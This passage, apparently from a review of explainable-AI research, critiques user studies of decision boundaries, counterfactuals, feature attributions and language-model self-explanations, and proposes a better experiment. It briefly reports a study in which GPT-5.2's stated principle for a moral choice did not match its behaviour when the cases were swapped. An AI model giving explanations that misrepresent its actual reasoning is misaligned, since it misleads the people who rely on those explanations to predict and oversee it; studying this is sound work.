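In *DIVINE*, Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people to draw the straight boundary of a classifier with two features. Each person saw either five or ten training examples on a grid, coloured by predicted class. Some sets of examples were random. Others contained the most influential examples, meaning those whose removal would change the classifier most. The rest, chosen with the paper's own method, contained examples that were influential but also spread out.

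The researchers scored each line by its cosine similarity to the true boundary, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means the opposite direction.

| Examples shown | Average score with 5 | Average score with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Influential and spread out | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Influential only | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Oddly, people did worse with ten random examples than with five. The spread of the scores suggests a reason. For ten influential examples, the standard deviation was 0.88, which is possible only if most scores were close to 1 or −1. Most people must therefore have drawn a line nearly parallel to the true one, and the average is low because some of those lines counted as pointing the opposite way. These people may have mixed up the two sides, although the examples were coloured, or the scoring may have given their lines a direction they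 didn't intend. The experiment shows that people can reconstruct a straight boundary from ten well-chosen points. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no evidence yet about boundaries with more features.

*Interpreting Shared Deep Learning Models via Explicable Boundary Trees* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) displays the decision boundaries of deep networks by arranging a small number of training images in a tree, where linked images are similar but have different labels. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, a tree built from 102 of the 60,000 training images matched the network's labels with a score of 99.72%.

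The tree can't classify a new image without the network, although it looks like a readable boundary with almost perfect global fidelity. It compares images by the probabilities the network gives them, and two images with nearly the same probabilities will nearly always have the same label. A person looking at the 102 images can't see those probabilities.

Ten people without experience in machine learning looked at pairs of images from either side of a neural network's boundary between 2 and 7. Nine of them believed they understood how the network told the two digits apart. Participants noticed that digits with a long horizontal line at the bottom were usually 2s, while those with a short line there or a line in the middle were usually 7s. The network behaved as expected when Wu and colleagues checked this on four images, but the researchers had selected the images themselves and had no comparison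 group. The observation is promising because it puts part of a 784-dimensional boundary into words, and a proper simulation test could have shown how far it holds.

### Points, intervals and house prices

Researchers have rarely tested counterfactual explanations on people. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite an estimate that only 7% of papers proposing a method for generating them include any evaluation with users. Their own experiment is one of the larger ones, with 236 people recruited online. It compared four groups:

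- The control group saw no explanations.
- The second group saw SHAP importance scores.
- The third saw point counterfactuals, which give a single altered house.
- The fourth saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature.

The model was a random forest that estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. Because it predicted a price rather than a class, it had no decision boundary, so the researchers created one by asking what would lower the price by €50,000. An interval explanation might describe a house with a living area of 90 to 100 square metres and a garden of 20 to 30 square metres.

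The abstract describes a within-subjects design, in which every participant would see every kind of explanation, but according to the methods section, each person was randomly assigned to one of the four groups. The comparisons are therefore between different people, and differences in ability add noise.

In the first block, participants saw 20 houses with the model's estimate and, except in the control group, an explanation. They then guessed the true price. Only the interval group had significantly smaller errors than the control group. On the researchers' transformed scale, the reductions were 0.164 for intervals, 0.123 for points (p = 0.079) and 0.097 for importance scores (p = 0.163). The interval result was only just significant, and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The results therefore don't support the abstract's claim that they "clearly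 show the superiority of interval explanations" over the others.

The second block came closest to a simulation test. Participants saw 20 more houses without the model's estimate, and had to guess both that estimate and the true price. After each guess they saw the right answers and an explanation. No group predicted the model's estimates significantly better than any other.

In the third block, participants chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own for each of 30 houses. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group, but that difference disappeared in the half of the trials where three of the ten features were hidden.

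Röber and colleagues interpret the first result as better understanding and the third as greater trust, but both could simply reflect reliance on the model. The model's estimates were generally closer to the truth than people's own, so anyone who stayed near them in the first block would have made smaller errors without understanding the model. The differences between men and women are consistent with this, since women relied on the model more and also had smaller errors. The second block was the only one in which people couldn't rely on the model's estimate, and the explanations made no detectable difference there. That block may also have been too hard a test, because few people could imitate a random forest with ten features after seeing a few dozen houses.

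### Rules, features and counterfactuals for loans

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in the form of similar examples, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals.

People did not make more accurate decisions with feature scores than with the other kinds of AI assistance. Counterfactuals, which participants found harder to understand, increased reliance on the system and reduced mental effort when its prediction was correct. Cau and Spano state in the abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, but elsewhere they say only that counterfactuals may have done so.

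As with the house prices, a better decision does not show that someone understood the model. An officer who approves whatever the system approves will decide well as long as the system does. People also relied on the system more when it reported high confidence, which they can do without an explanation. Still, the result for counterfactuals is a problem for anyone who chooses explanations by asking people which ones are clear, because the format people found harder to understand was the one that seemed to help.

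### Explanations that language models write

Language models used as classifiers can also explain their answers in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions, and 28 volunteers predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it.

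The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, they had to guess. Some switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a plausible but irrelevant detail.

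The same explanations appeared far more useful when other language models did the predicting. Across explanations from three models, the gain averaged about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The scoring may account for part of this gain. The judges could decline to guess, so an explanation could raise their scores just by making them decline less often. Before seeing explanations, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than chance. On the questions that people also answered, the judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

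### Machines in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* proposes training a program to replace the participants, using the information they would see, partly to help researchers design studies with people. If the program can predict the model, that information is enough to make the prediction, but the results from the 28 volunteers suggest that people often can't find what they need in it. The results below are therefore about what explanations contain.

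In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared feature attributions put into words with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three language models answered questions about short passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the increase in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across the three models.

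| What the judge saw | Gain |
|---|---|
| The most influential word or word-piece | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| A justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The same attribution method was useless or quite useful depending on whether it scored words or sentences. Rewriting the explanations more fluently didn't help, which is another reason not to choose explanations by how well they read.

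The step-by-step reasoning was the most informative, but much of that information was about the passage rather than the model. When the judge used one model's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for the model that wrote the reasoning. About three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to that model. The attributions were not tested this way, so some of their gain may also come from information about the passage.

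Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, worked with something closer to the classifiers in the rest of the field. They had 18 language models, including the then-current GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer yes-or-no questions, mostly about rows of a table, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A panel of five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answers for real cases that differed in one or two features. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that an explanation removed:

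gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises predictors' accuracy from 80% to 84% removes a fifth of their errors, so its gain is 0.2. The 18 models' explanations of their own answers had gains between 0.11 and 0.37. But 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

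A model's own explanation was slightly more useful for predicting it than one by a different model that had given the same answer, with a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. This comparison doesn't show, as Mayne and colleagues conclude, that a model's explanations contain information nobody could derive from its inputs and outputs, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had never observed the model in question. An analyst with a thousand of that model's answers might do better than either.

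Prose based on SHAP values did worse. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, which again is not a classification task. The judges predicted whether altered inputs would raise the forecast, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time when given SHAP values and 57.9% when also given the prose, but the difference was not significant. In another experiment, the judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. Prose written for a different week raised their confidence about as much as the correct prose did, and neither significantly improved their accuracy.

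When Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model distorted data, the judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without the prose explanations and only 15% with them. The fluent explanations apparently made bad input look normal. It is not yet known whether people would react the same way.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments showed one group a classifier's decision boundary and another group its feature attributions, then asked both groups the same questions. The experiments are still relevant to the four views, but more to some than to others.

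The results give little practical support to the definition that equates interpretation with the decision boundary, though they don't contradict it. People can use a whole classifier when it fits in a decision table, and they can draw a straight line to separate coloured points. For a neural network, however, the display that came closest to showing the boundary did not clearly improve people's predictions.

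There is slightly better evidence that feature attributions help people predict a model, and it favours LIME over SHAP. This makes sense because the undergraduates saw LIME's weights and constant, which form a small formula for the model's behaviour near one input, whereas SHAP values don't necessarily show what happens when a feature changes.

People who define interpretability as comprehension can test whether an explanation helps people predict the model. Most explanations do poorly on this test, and people's confidence can rise sharply while their accuracy barely changes. The mechanistic view remains untested, and its supporters would need to ask different questions, such as how the lender's decisions would change if an engineer changed a particular line of the program.

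A direct comparison should use a classifier with a nonlinear boundary. With a linear one, people can work out the whole formula from either display, so the experiment would test only their arithmetic. The classifier should also have more than two features, because a chart of a two-feature boundary, like the revised lender's, shows every answer. This requirement may be unfair to boundary displays, since they cover the test inputs as well as the examples, and their supporters see that as their main advantage. One solution is to run the test twice, first with the displays in view and then without them, to separate what people can look up from what they have learned.

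The attributions also need a fair test, so they should explain the difference between two logits and come with a stated baseline. The experiment should not ask participants which feature mattered most, because those with attributions could read out the answer, even though *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* lists this question among the ways to measure understanding of a boundary. The experiment also needs one group that studies the same examples for the same time without explanations, and another that receives explanations belonging to other inputs. Participants should never see the model's prediction for a test input, or reliance on it could again be mistaken for understanding.

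The groups must also be large enough. Suppose people predict the model correctly 65% of the time with one display and 75% with the other. Researchers would need about 325 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But answers from the same person are not independent. If each person answers 32 questions, and a tenth of the variation in correctness comes from differences between people, each group needs about 42 people. That is roughly ten times as many as saw each combination of dataset and explanation in Hase and Bansal's experiment.
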